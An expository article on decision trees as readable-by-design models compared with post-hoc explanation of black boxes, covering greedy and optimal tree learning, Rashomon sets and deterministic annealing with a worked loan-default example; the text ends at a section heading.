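# Tree-structured partitions as interpretable models, compared with explaining black boxes after training

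## Cells, trees and two ways to explain a model

A decision tree is a predictive model that sorts cases into groups by a series of simple tests and makes one prediction, or applies one short formula, in each group. Since the early 1960s, statisticians and computer scientists have written programs that learn such trees from data. Part of their appeal is that a person can follow the tests down the tree and see how a case arrived at its prediction. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, is harder to follow, and researchers have developed separate methods that try to explain such models after training. Researchers have disagreed for years, most openly since 2018, about whether it serves people better to give them a readable model or to explain a black box.

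### Learning a function from examples

Trees and neural networks are both commonly trained by supervised learning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what people want when they ask for a model they can understand, describes supervised learning as a process in which an algorithm takes in many pairs of inputs and known outputs and produces a model that predicts the output for new inputs. Each input is a list of features, which are recorded facts about a case, and the model is a function that maps those features to a prediction. The task is called classification if the prediction is a category and regression if it is a number.

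This set-up doesn't require the function to be sensible. The essay gives the example of a dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A classifier trained on it might label everything orange a basketball and still score well on new images from the same collection. The score alone would not show that the classifier was wrongly relying on colour. To find out what a model relies on, people need to be able to read the model or have another way to examine it.

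In a small invented example, a lender has records of 1,000 past loan applicants, 345 of whom defaulted (failed to repay). For each applicant, the lender knows the debt ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) and whether the person has missed a payment before. A tree sorts the applicants with two tests. If the debt ratio is above 0.4, the tree predicts default. Otherwise, its prediction depends on whether the applicant has missed a payment.

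| Cell | Who is in it | People | Defaults | Prediction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Debt ratio above 0.4 | 400 | 250 | Default | 150 |
| B | Debt ratio at most 0.4, missed payment | 100 | 70 | Default | 30 |
| C | Debt ratio at most 0.4, no missed payment | 500 | 25 | Repay | 25 |

The tree's predictions are wrong for 205 of the 1,000. That is not especially good, but predicting that everyone would repay would be wrong for 345.

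### Partitions, cells and paths

The input space is the set of all possible inputs, here every combination of a debt ratio and a payment record. A partition divides that space into regions that do not overlap and together cover all of it. Each region is called a cell and has an explicit test for whether an input lies in it. A tree creates its partition through splits, which are tests that divide a region. A leaf is a region that no test divides further, so each leaf is a cell. A path is the sequence of tests from the root, where every case starts, to a leaf. The loan tree has two splits and three leaves, and the path to leaf B is "debt ratio at most 0.4, missed payment".

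A path through a tree need not test every feature. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, illustrates this with a toy tree that sorts Saturday mornings by their weather. If the sky is overcast, the tree reaches its answer without testing humidity or wind. In the loan example, 200 people have missed a payment, 100 in B and 100 in A, but the tree never tests the payment record of people in A. Of the 100 people in A with a missed payment, 70 default (70 per cent), as do 180 of the 300 without one (60 per cent), so splitting A by payment record would change nobody's prediction. But at lower debt ratios, the default rate is 70 per cent for people with a missed payment and 5 per cent for people without one. Statisticians call this an interaction (the effect of one feature depends on the value of another), and trees are well suited to showing it.

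One formula covers every model of this type:

f(x) = Σₖ 1[x in cell k] · gₖ(x)

Here x is the input and the sum runs over all cells. The indicator 1[x in cell k] equals 1 if x lies in cell k and 0 otherwise, and gₖ is the local model, the rule that makes predictions inside cell k. The cells cover the space without overlapping, so exactly one indicator equals 1 for any input, and the sum reduces to that cell's local model. In the loan tree, each local model is a constant, "default" in A and B and "repay" in C. A lender who preferred probabilities could instead use the share of defaults in each cell, which is 0.625 in A, 0.70 in B and 0.05 in C.

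Much of the case for trees rests on that reduction to one term, which can be called localisation. Each prediction, error or change belongs to one identifiable cell. If the lender switched the prediction in B to "repay", the errors in B would rise from 30 to 70, but the predictions for the 900 applicants outside B would not change. Adjusting one weight in a neural network may also change predictions for applicants outside the group the adjustment was meant to affect.

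*Classification and regression trees* (Loh, 2011) describes the solution to any classification problem as a partition of the input space, with one set of inputs for each class. On that view, a neural network that predicts "default" or "repay" divides the space in two, as the loan tree does. The two models differ in whether anyone can state where the boundary runs. A standard tree splits on one feature at a time, so its cells are rectangles, or boxes when there are more than two features, and a few inequalities describe each one. One can also pick a few representative points, or prototypes, and let each cell hold the inputs that lie closer to its prototype than to any other. Such a cell still has an explicit test, but the reader has to compare distances to apply it.

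The local models need not be constants, so the number of cells doesn't fully measure a tree's complexity. Loh compares several trees that predict how much air 654 children and teenagers can forcibly breathe out. With a constant in every leaf, one of the trees needs ten leaves, most of them produced by splits on height. Five leaves are enough if each can hold a straight line in a single feature, and three are enough if each can hold a curve. Loh describes the total complexity as shared between the tree and its local models. A three-leaf tree with a forty-term formula in each leaf would therefore still be complex.

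### What "easier to inspect" means

People praise trees as easy to inspect but don't always say what that means. Here it means that a person can trace any one prediction, list every kind of case the model distinguishes, and say where the model errs.

Tracing is the easiest to picture. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.3 and a missed payment fails the first test, passes the second and ends up in B. Anyone can repeat these steps by hand, and they are the same steps the model takes.

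*History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, by Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara, gives a real example of listing a tree's groups. The tree sorts 5,235 heads of families by hourly earnings into ten final groups, each listed with its size and average wage. For example, the 1,651 single people without a college degree average $8.55 an hour, and the 201 married men aged 40 or over with a degree average $28.04. The ten sizes add up to 5,235, so the reader can check that the list leaves nobody out.

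A tree can also show where its errors are. In *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, Loh (2014) draws a tree for a classic dataset of 150 irises of three types and writes beneath each leaf how many flowers it holds and how many it misclassifies. The leaves misclassify 0 of 50, 5 of 54 and 1 of 46 flowers. Overall accuracy is 96 per cent, but the leaf counts show that five of the six mistakes are in one leaf, which holds the flowers whose petals are longer but less than 1.75 centimetres wide.

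The tree shape alone does not guarantee these abilities. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that a tree can grow very large while the path from root to leaf stays short. A tree in which every path has ten yes-or-no tests can have 1,024 leaves. Tracing one applicant through it takes only ten steps, but listing its cells takes 1,024 lines, which hardly anyone will read. The essay concludes that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Sparsity, the smallness of a model, therefore matters a good deal, and for trees the usual measure is the number of leaves.

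A readable model does not explain the world either. Morgan and colleagues write beneath their earnings table that college graduates "need to move to a different state". Their tree shows only that, among married male graduates in their thirties, the 155 who lived outside the state they grew up in averaged $25.30 an hour, and the 174 who had stayed averaged $16.86. Moving may raise pay, or people may move when they already have a better offer, in which case the advice is worthless. The split is also one of the last that the program made, and the researchers warn that the last few splits can easily be idiosyncratic unless the analyst tests them on a separate sample. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the general distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where "explanation" refers to how a model works, as opposed to how the world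 works.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Rudin calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary. By the second condition, even the three-cell loan tree would be a black box to applicants if the lender refused to publish it, and no advance in machine learning would help them. An inherently interpretable model is "constrained in model form", which means its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow its own computation. Rudin adds that the right constraint depends on the field, so no single definition fits every case. Most people would consider small trees interpretable, along with short linear formulas, which have no cells.

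A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. One common form is the surrogate, a simpler model that an analyst fits to imitate the black box. Suppose the lender decides with a neural network, and an analyst has fitted the three-cell tree to the network's outputs instead of to the repayment records. The tree could look identical, but it no longer makes the decisions. Its fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the network. If that share is 90 per cent, then for 100 of the 1,000 applicants the tree's path describes a decision that the lender did not make. Even where the two agree, the network may have reached its answer in a different way.

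Besides surrogates, some methods explain a trained model by pointing to similar past cases, and others, such as the widely used LIME and SHAP, assign each feature a share in a single prediction. All of them leave the original model unchanged. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, how well a model predicts, from descriptive accuracy, how well an interpretation captures the relationships that the model has learned. Restricting the model's form makes the description reliable but may reduce predictive accuracy. Explaining the model after training doesn't affect its predictions, but the description may be inaccurate. Rudin argues that restricting the form generally doesn't reduce predictive accuracy when the features are meaningful, and much of the dispute is about whether she is right.

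Explanations also differ in scope. In the standard terms, used in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), a local explanation covers one prediction and a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. A tree's local and global explanations are consistent because the path for one applicant is part of the whole diagram. With a black box, an explanation of why the network turned down one applicant may be sound for that person and similar people but misleading about how the network treats everyone else. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most of the methods then available were at best reliable locally and misleading globally.

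The literature uses "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that neither inherent interpretability nor post-hoc explainability has a formal definition, and two other papers use the terms in nearly opposite ways. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), interpretability concerns the patterns in the data and explainability concerns the mechanics of the model. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), interpretability concerns the model's structure or behaviour, and explainability means connecting that behaviour to physical principles or causes. Whatever the labels, a model that people can follow is different from a separate account of one that they cannot.

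### A short history

Trees began in survey research. William Belson proposed a way of segmenting samples for marketing in 1959, and in 1963 James Morgan and John Sonquist published what Loh counts as the first regression tree algorithm, the Automatic Interaction Detector. Sonquist, Baker and Morgan (1973), in *Searching for Structure*, recall it as a rebellion against the restrictive assumptions of conventional techniques. The program did what researchers had long been doing with their data, but reproducibly and with a strategy stated in advance. Statisticians paid little attention at first, and a simulation in 1972 showed that the program could badly overfit, mistaking accidents of the sample for patterns. Interest revived in the 1980s, and CART appeared in a 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. Friedman, in an interview with Fisher (2015), *A Conversation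 with Jerry Friedman*, remembers cutting data into boxes to speed up the search for nearest neighbours, and then realising that the boxes could do the classifying by themselves. Quinlan's program ID3 came instead from Earl Hunt's work on concept learning in the 1960s, and Quinlan developed it in response to a problem about chess endgames. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, put trees to a new use as post-hoc explanations. Their algorithm TREPAN queried a trained neural network and grew a tree that imitated its answers. In 2018 Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models, while *Explaining Explanations in AI*, from the same year, called for better, interactive post-hoc methods that would help people contest a decision.

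## How a tree learns box-shaped cells

A program that learns the loan tree starts with 1,000 records and no cells, and has to choose which feature to test, where to put the threshold and when to stop. CART and C4.5 (Quinlan's 1993 successor to ID3) make these choices one split at a time. Both are greedy, meaning they take the split that looks best at each step and never revise it. Newer programs search for the best whole tree under a limit or penalty on size, which can take far longer. Whether the result is worth the extra time depends largely on readability, because a tree that uses a hundred leaves where eight would do is hard to inspect.

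### Choosing one split at a time

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes the greedy procedure for building a tree from a set of cases. If all the cases belong to one class, or the tree has reached its size limit, the program stops and makes a leaf that predicts the majority class. Otherwise it scores every candidate split, uses the best one to divide the cases in two, and repeats the procedure on each part.

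The program takes its candidate splits from the data. A yes-or-no feature such as the payment record gives one split. For a numerical feature, the program sorts the cases and tries one threshold between each pair of neighbouring values, since two thresholds in the same gap would divide the cases identically. If 1,000 applicants have 1,000 different debt ratios, there are 999 thresholds to try. The program can score them all in a single pass through the sorted list, so greedy learning is about as fast as sorting.

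To compare candidates, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. CART uses Gini impurity. If a share p of a group defaulted, then

Gini = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A group's impurity is the chance that two random draws from it have different outcomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same outcome and highest, at 0.5, when half the group defaulted. A split's score is the impurity of the whole group minus the average impurity of its two parts, weighted by the number of people in each.

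Of the 1,000 applicants, 345 defaulted, so the impurity at the root is 0.452. Suppose the best threshold for the debt ratio is 0.4. The program then has two serious candidates.

| First split | Groups | Impurity of each | Weighted average | Fall from 0.452 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio above 0.4? | 400 people, 250 defaults; 600 people, 95 defaults | 0.469; 0.267 | 0.347 | 0.105 |
| Missed payment? | 200 people, 140 defaults; 800 people, 205 defaults | 0.420; 0.381 | 0.389 | 0.063 |

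The tree splits on the debt ratio first. The high-debt group is slightly more mixed than the applicants as a whole, but the split scores well because the other 600 people are much less mixed. C4.5 measures impurity by entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and would make the same choice, because entropy falls by 0.170 with the debt split and by 0.096 with the alternative.

The program then repeats the procedure inside each group. Among the 600 people with lower debt, a split on the payment record reduces the impurity from 0.267 to 0.149 and creates cells B and C. Among the 400 with high debt, the same split reduces it only from 0.469 to 0.465, and both halves still get the prediction "default". A program with no stopping rule would make this split anyway, because it still reduces the impurity slightly. It would then keep cutting the debt ratio into finer slices until every leaf held a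 single outcome or no feature could separate the people left in it. Most of those slices would reflect chance patterns in the sample.

Greedy programs, which choose one split at a time, score splits by impurity rather than by errors because many useful splits don't prevent any errors straight away. Gini impurity and entropy are strictly concave, so they fall whenever the two parts have different default rates, even if every prediction stays the same. They therefore favour some splits that reduce errors only after a later split. Van der Linden and colleagues tested the choice of score on 109 datasets. Greedy trees predicted new cases better with a strictly concave score, but programs that optimise the whole tree did better when they counted errors directly.

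### Pruning

The usual approach is to grow a large tree and then prune it, because a program that stops as soon as no split looks worthwhile might miss a good split just below a poor one. CART applies a penalty for each leaf and removes branches that prevent too few errors to outweigh the penalty for their extra leaves. Analysts usually choose the penalty by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly hold back part of the data and see which penalty gives the best predictions on it. In the loan example, any penalty, however small, removes the split of cell A into people with and without a missed payment, because that split prevents no errors.

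When C4.5 prunes a tree, it treats the errors in each leaf as a sample from a larger population and uses a high estimate of the true error rate, especially for small leaves. For a leaf with n cases and no errors, the estimated number of errors is n(1 − 0.25^(1/n)) at the default setting. A leaf that classifies all five of its cases correctly therefore counts as having 1.2 errors, a rate of 24 per cent, while a leaf with 500 cases and no errors counts as having 1.4, a rate of less than 0.3 per cent. C4.5 keeps a branch that isolates five people only if the branch reduces training errors by enough to offset this penalty.

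### Where the greedy choice fails

Pruning only removes splits, so it can't add ones that the program missed. The standard example of a missed split is XOR ("exclusive or"), in which the class is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. Suppose there are 400 cases, 100 for each combination of the two features. Half of them belong to class 1, so the impurity at the root is 0.5. A split on either feature produces two groups of 200, each with 100 cases of class 1, so the impurity stays at 0.5.

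Splitting on one feature and then on the other would classify all 400 cases correctly with four leaves. A greedy program that requires every split to bring some improvement stops at the root and makes 200 errors. A program that splits anyway might choose one of the two useful features, and then the second step would be easy. But if the data also contain an irrelevant feature that happens to differ slightly between the classes, the program will split on that feature instead. With dozens of irrelevant features, it could use up all its permitted depth on them.

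Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that for any depth limit, there are data on which a greedy tree does hardly better than a coin toss while another tree of the same depth gets almost everything right. Real data are seldom like this. In the loan data, for instance, each feature is informative by itself. A more common failure is that the greedy tree predicts well but is larger than it needs to be. For Monk 2, a small classic test dataset, *Interpretable machine learning* shows a tree with 16 leaves from CART and one with nine from GOSDT, a program that looks for the best balance between accuracy and size.

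### Searching for the best small tree

GOSDT is the work of Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. In its basic form, it looks for the tree with the lowest value of

objective = share of errors + λ × number of leaves

The constant λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.02, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it prevents more than 20 errors per 1,000 training cases. In the loan example, a single leaf has an error of 0.345, the best tree with two leaves has 0.245, and the best with three has 0.205. The second leaf is therefore worth adding if λ is below 0.10, and the third only if λ is below 0.04. A fourth leaf, made by splitting cell A, is never worth adding.

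There are only nine possible trees with two yes-or-no features and at most two levels of splits, so a program could try them all. With 20 features and at most four levels, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Exact programs have to rely on shortcuts that often work well in practice.

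One shortcut is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the solutions to smaller ones. It works for trees because of localisation. Once a split has divided the cases, the best way to continue on the left doesn't depend on what happens on the right. Let S be a set of cases, d the number of levels still available and n the size of the whole dataset. Then

best(S, d) = the smaller of
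- λ + errors(S) / n, the cost of making S a leaf
- the minimum, over all splits, of best(S_left, d − 1) + best(S_right, d − 1)

If no levels remain, only the leaf is available. The program also stores each solution for reuse. The 100 low-debt applicants with a missed payment are the same people whether the tree tests debt or missed payments first. GOSDT identifies a subproblem by the cases in it, so it needs to solve for them only once.

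The other shortcut, branch and bound, discards large families of trees without building them. Suppose λ = 0.02 and the search has already found the three-leaf loan tree, whose objective is 0.205 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.265. The program now considers trees that test for a missed payment first and put all 800 people without one in a single leaf. That leaf has 205 errors. Among the other 200 people, 60 repaid. If the records show only whether a debt ratio is above or below 0.4, each of these 60 has the same recorded values as some people who defaulted, and defaulters are the majority on both sides of 0.4. Every tree in this family therefore makes at least 265 errors and has at least two leaves, so its objective is at least 0.265 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.305. The program can discard the whole family because the three-leaf tree already has a lower objective.

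When such a search finishes, it has proved that no better tree for the training data can be built from the splits it considered. A greedy program, as Lin and colleagues point out, gives no indication of how far its tree is from the best one. Most exact programs accept only yes-or-no features, so analysts first turn each numerical feature into a few threshold questions. A common way to reduce the number of thresholds is to drop any that lie between two neighbouring cases of the same class, but Lin and colleagues construct a dataset on which this lowers the best achievable accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent.

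An exact search for the best tree may also take too long to finish. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) warns that an interrupted dynamic programming search typically returns an incomplete or lopsided tree, which may be worse than a greedy one. In 2021, *Interpretable machine learning* put the practical range of exact search at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features, solved in about ten minutes. Van der Linden and colleagues now put it at hundreds of thousands of cases, but a search with many features or deep trees can still fail to finish.

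### Searching hard only near the root

Babbar and colleagues noticed that exact programs spend most of their effort on the lower splits, where it matters least, because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Near the leaves, where few cases and few further splits remain, greedy choices are usually close to the best ones. A poor choice near the root harms the tree much more than one near the leaves.

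SPLIT, a program by Babbar and colleagues, searches fully down to a fixed lookahead depth. It judges each possible top of the tree by completing it greedily and computing the objective of the result. It then keeps the best top, discards the greedy completions, and runs an exact search inside each of the top's cells, where the remaining problem is small. For trees with five levels, Babbar and colleagues use a lookahead of two. On the XOR data, a lookahead of one would be enough, because after a first split on either feature, a greedy second split separates the classes perfectly, and the completed tree shows that the first split was good.

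In its developers' tests, SPLIT was often more than 100 times as fast as the exact alternatives. On the Bike dataset, used to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, while GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds to reach a similar objective on test data. A simpler variant, LicketySPLIT, looks one level ahead at every node and usually needed about a second. For very small trees, all the programs take around a second, and SPLIT can be a little slower than the others. SPLIT also doesn't prove that its tree is optimal, so a user can't tell from its output alone whether a better tree exists.

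*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, June 2026) compared the best tree found by the program PRAXIS with the proven optimum on up to 50 versions of real datasets, at three settings of λ. The two trees had equal objective values every time, which suggests that the missing proof seldom matters. On a dataset of news articles, PRAXIS needed less than three minutes and the exact program more than 20 hours. This comparison can be made only where the exact search finishes, so it can't rule out gaps on the hardest problems.

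### What a better search gains

Babbar and colleagues put the average gap in accuracy between greedy and optimal trees at one to two percentage points, and they cite Demirović and colleagues, who found gaps of up to ten points on some datasets. Other researchers have found that CART predicts better than supposedly optimal trees. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to how the comparisons were set up. Researchers who propose exact methods tend to give both programs the same depth limit, while those who propose something else tend to let CART grow trees without a depth limit.

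They therefore ran both comparisons on their 109 datasets and measured accuracy on cases not used to build the trees. With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were on average 1.3 points more accurate than CART's at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a limit, CART was marginally more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. Exact search therefore offers very little to someone who cares only about accuracy, but the difference in size is important to someone who wants to read the tree.

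The difference does not shrink as data accumulate. Van der Linden and colleagues generated artificial cases from a known tree with eight leaves. Given enough cases, both programs predicted perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves. When they limited CART to a depth of four, one level more than the true tree has, its accuracy stayed at 98 per cent however many cases it received, because beyond a certain point more data only reinforced the same greedy choices. On a real dataset about electricity, with 10,000 training cases, CART needed more than a hundred leaves to match an optimal tree with eight.

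Critics have also worried that an exhaustive search will find patterns that exist only by chance. Van der Linden and colleagues saw this on small samples when they didn't tune the size of the tree. With tuning, the optimal trees predicted better than greedy trees of the same depth. Their datasets had only two classes and at most 50 features, no more than eight of them numerical, so these average results may not hold for datasets with many more features. Both kinds of tree also split on one feature at a time, so they have to approximate a slanted boundary with boxes.

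### Small changes, different trees

Changing a few training records can change even a provably optimal tree. Suppose the lender sets λ to 0.038. With 1,000 records, the penalty for the third leaf then equals 38 errors. The leaf prevents 40, so the optimal tree keeps cell B. If two of the 70 people in B who defaulted had repaid instead, the leaf would prevent only 36 errors, which is less than the penalty. The optimal tree would then merge cells B and C, and the prediction for all 100 people in B would switch from "default" to "repay".

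Greedy trees are unstable for a similar reason. If two candidate splits have nearly equal scores, a few records can determine which one is used first. The two splits send different people left and right, so every later split is chosen using different groups, and the resulting trees may have little in common. Pruning doesn't help much, because it only removes branches and doesn't reorder the remaining tests.

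Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, tested how removing data affects which trees do well. From a survey on whether people would accept a coupon for an expensive restaurant, they removed 1 per cent of the respondents, chosen by income or by how often they went to such restaurants. The best tree could change, but trees that had done well on the full data generally still did well. They also prove that if an analyst removes K of n cases, the new best tree's objective on the full data must be within a fraction 2K / (n × best objective) of the old optimum. For the loan tree with λ = 0.02, removing any ten applicants gives 20 / 265, so the replacement tree must already have been within about 7.5 per cent of the optimum.

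### All the near-best trees

That collection of near-best trees has a name. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose performance is within a small margin of the best. For trees, the usual definition is

objective(T) ≤ (1 + ε) × objective(best tree)

where the analyst chooses the margin ε. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed the title of a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In the loan example, with λ = 0.02 and a margin of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.2915, and five of the nine possible trees are below it.

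| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first, then missed payment for people with lower debt | 3 | 205 | 0.265 |
| Missed payment first, then debt ratio for people without one | 3 | 205 | 0.265 |
| Debt ratio only | 2 | 245 | 0.285 |
| Debt ratio first, then missed payment on both sides | 4 | 205 | 0.285 |
| Missed payment first, then debt ratio on both sides | 4 | 205 | 0.285 |

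The two three-leaf trees tie for best, and they make the same prediction for every applicant. Both predict default for anyone who has a high debt ratio or a missed payment. But for an applicant with both problems, the path through one tree is "debt ratio above 0.4" and through the other is "missed payment". The greedy program built the first tree because splitting on debt ratio reduced impurity more at the first step.

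Rashomon sets can be enormous. TreeFARMS, by Xin and colleagues, was the first program to list them completely for sparse trees. It runs GOSDT once to find the best objective and computes the limit from that value. Then it searches again and discards a partial tree only if its lower bound exceeds this looser limit. Because the number of errors is a whole number, many trees have exactly the same objective, and TreeFARMS saves memory by storing them together. On Monk 2, with 169 cases and 11 yes-or-no features, it found about 10⁸ trees within 10 per cent of the best. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for predicting rearrest, a margin of 15 per cent gave 10¹² trees. On a dataset of congressional votes, the set contained a single tree.

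The figure for Monk 2 partly reflects a low penalty per leaf. With λ at 0.01 and 169 cases, the penalty for an extra leaf is smaller than that for two errors, which leaves room for many superfluous splits. Still, rerunning an ordinary program a few times would show little of the variety. Xin and colleagues ran four other methods for about as long as TreeFARMS, three of which generated trees by refitting to random samples of the data. On Monk 2, none found more than about 20,000 distinct trees, and most of those were not good enough to belong to the set.

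### Faster ways to list them

Listing every good tree takes a lot of computation, and much of the recent work tries to reduce it. RESPLIT, by Babbar and colleagues, uses SPLIT to find promising tops of trees and then calls TreeFARMS to list good small subtrees below each one. On the Bike data, it cut the time to analyze which features matter from 14,330 seconds to 194, with almost identical results. The quality of the approximation varies by dataset. On Bike, 370 of the 380 trees that RESPLIT returned belonged to the true set. On a dataset about HIV, only 243 of 460 did, although nearly all the others were close.

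*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces SORTD, a program that keeps the search exact but produces the trees in order, starting with the best. A user who wants only the top thousand can stop there, without guessing a suitable margin in advance. SORTD was up to 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS.

PRAXIS goes back to approximation. At each possible split, it completes both sides with a fast method based on LicketySPLIT and drops the split if the total exceeds the limit. It can miss a good tree if the fast method does badly on one side. Heile and colleagues found that on each of 22 datasets, it recovered on average at least 98 per cent of the true set. On Churn, which has 472 yes-or-no features, it took 35 seconds, while SORTD took more than 34 hours. On Churn and on the electricity data, none of RESPLIT's trees fell within the estimated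 limit, and PRAXIS found over a million trees better than RESPLIT's best.

All these programs need yes-or-no features, so their Rashomon sets depend on thresholds that someone chose beforehand. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, August 2026) presented the first published exact method that uses the order of numerical values. Suppose the best possible tree after splitting the debt ratio at 0.40 exceeds the limit by 12 errors. Moving the threshold past one applicant can change the number of errors by at most one. Any threshold with fewer than 12 applicants between it and 0.40 must therefore also exceed the limit, so the program can skip it. On the Bike data with every possible threshold, the exact version of ArborEnum took 23 minutes, while SORTD took 24 hours. On two of the larger datasets, the exact version did not finish within its limits of 100 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory.

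As Heile and colleagues added finer thresholds, the Rashomon sets, which contain the near-best trees, grew larger. Some sets gained new features, and more people received conflicting predictions from different trees. The important features usually appeared early, but the number of conflicting predictions took longer to stabilize. A Rashomon set computed from a few coarse thresholds may therefore make a dataset look less ambiguous than it is.

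### Reading one tree as a finding

The best trees for a dataset can have different first splits, so it is risky to treat a learned tree's first split as the most important fact in the data, as people tend to do. In the loan example, only one of the two best trees splits on debt ratio first. On Monk 2, Xin and colleagues expected the near-best trees to share a first split but found that they didn't. The ten best trees also had quite different structures.

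A claim is better supported if it holds for every tree in the Rashomon set. Xin and colleagues calculate how much each near-best tree relies on a feature by altering that feature's values and measuring how much the objective worsens. They then report the lowest and highest reliance in the set. In a survey about coupons for bars, how often a person already went to bars was the most important feature in every near-best tree. On COMPAS, features that count prior offences were very important to some near-best trees, but this does not show that every good tree needs them.

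In the loan example, all five near-best trees of this size use the debt ratio, but one doesn't use the payment record. This result depends on the chosen λ, margin, depth and thresholds. It describes prediction in one set of records and doesn't show that debt causes default.

Xin and colleagues see this variety as an opportunity because the lender can search the set for a tree that is fairer or easier to use. Separately, some researchers infer from large Rashomon sets that accurate simple models are likely to exist. For the 100 people in cell B, however, the outcome depends on which near-best tree the lender chooses. The tree that uses only the debt ratio predicts they will repay, while the other four predict they will default.

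## How annealing learns a tree of nearest-prototype cells

The trees described so far split on one feature at a time, and the programs that learn them need all the records before they start. Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Multi-Resolution Online Deterministic Annealing*, instead learn a tree-shaped partition from cases that arrive one at a time, and define each cell by a representative point rather than a list of thresholds. They work out the mathematics of the method in some detail and call the result explainable, but the evidence for that claim is much weaker.

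### Cells around prototypes

Prototype i has position μᵢ, and d(x, μᵢ) is its distance from an input x. Its cell, called a Voronoi cell, contains the inputs that are closer to it than to any other prototype. Like the leaf of a box tree, a cell can carry any kind of local model. The algorithm describes part of the space in more detail by placing new prototypes inside an existing cell, which divides it into smaller cells.

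Older methods such as k-means also place prototypes, by repeatedly assigning each case to its nearest prototype and moving each prototype to the average of its cases. The analyst has to choose the number of prototypes in advance, and poor starting positions can lead to a poor final arrangement. Annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal, starts with one prototype and adds more. In the 1990s, Kenneth Rose described a version for stored datasets. In *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering* (2021), Mavridis and Baras adapted it to data that arrive one case at a time. They added the tree in another paper the same year.

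### Distortion, entropy and temperature

During training, a case doesn't belong wholly to one prototype. It belongs to prototype i with probability p(i | x), and its probabilities add up to 1. The average distortion D measures how far cases lie from the prototypes that represent them:

D = average over cases of Σᵢ p(i | x) · d(x, μᵢ)

The entropy H measures how evenly the cases are shared out among prototypes. Apart from a term that depends only on the data,

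H = − average over cases of Σᵢ p(i | x) · log p(i | x)

It is 0 when every case belongs to one prototype with certainty and highest when every case belongs equally to all of them. The algorithm looks for the lowest value of

F = (1 − λ)D − λH

where λ lies between 0 and 1. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty per leaf in the previous section.) The ratio T = λ / (1 − λ) is the temperature. At a high temperature, entropy dominates and the assignments are vague. As T falls towards 0, distortion dominates and each case ends up with its nearest prototype.

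For fixed prototypes, the best probabilities follow from a short calculation. Take one case and write dᵢ for its distance from prototype i and pᵢ for its probability. The algorithm has to minimise (1 − λ) Σ pᵢdᵢ + λ Σ pᵢ log pᵢ while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. With a multiplier ν for that constraint, setting the derivative for each pᵢ to zero gives

(1 − λ)dᵢ + λ(1 + log pᵢ) + ν = 0

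so log pᵢ equals −dᵢ / T plus a constant that is the same for every prototype. Therefore

pᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ / T)

Suppose a case lies at distance 1 from one prototype and 3 from another. The probability that it belongs to the nearer one is 0.55 at T = 10, 0.88 at T = 1, and almost 1 at T = 0.1.

The algorithm then holds the probabilities fixed and moves the prototypes. The best position for each is the centroid, the average of all cases weighted by how strongly they belong to it:

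μᵢ = Σ p(i | x) · x / Σ p(i | x)

This rule doesn't hold for every distance. If d is the plain absolute difference between two numbers, for instance, the best single representative is the median. It does hold for Bregman divergences, which have the form

d(x, μ) = φ(x) − φ(μ) − φ′(μ)(x − μ)

for some strictly convex function φ. This is the gap at x between the curve φ and its tangent at μ. With φ(x) = x² it is the squared distance (x − μ)², and another choice of φ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions. The derivative with respect to μ is −φ″(μ)(x − μ), so the weighted sum of x − μ must be zero at the best position, and that makes μ the weighted average. Mavridis and Baras also prove a converse in the 2021 paper: if the mean is always the unique best representative, the distance must be a Bregman divergence.

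These distances also produce cells with flat sides, as Mavridis and Johansson (2024) point out in *Real-time Hybrid System Identification with Online Deterministic Annealing*. The term φ(x) cancels in the difference between the distances from x to two prototypes, leaving only a linear function of x.

### How one prototype becomes two

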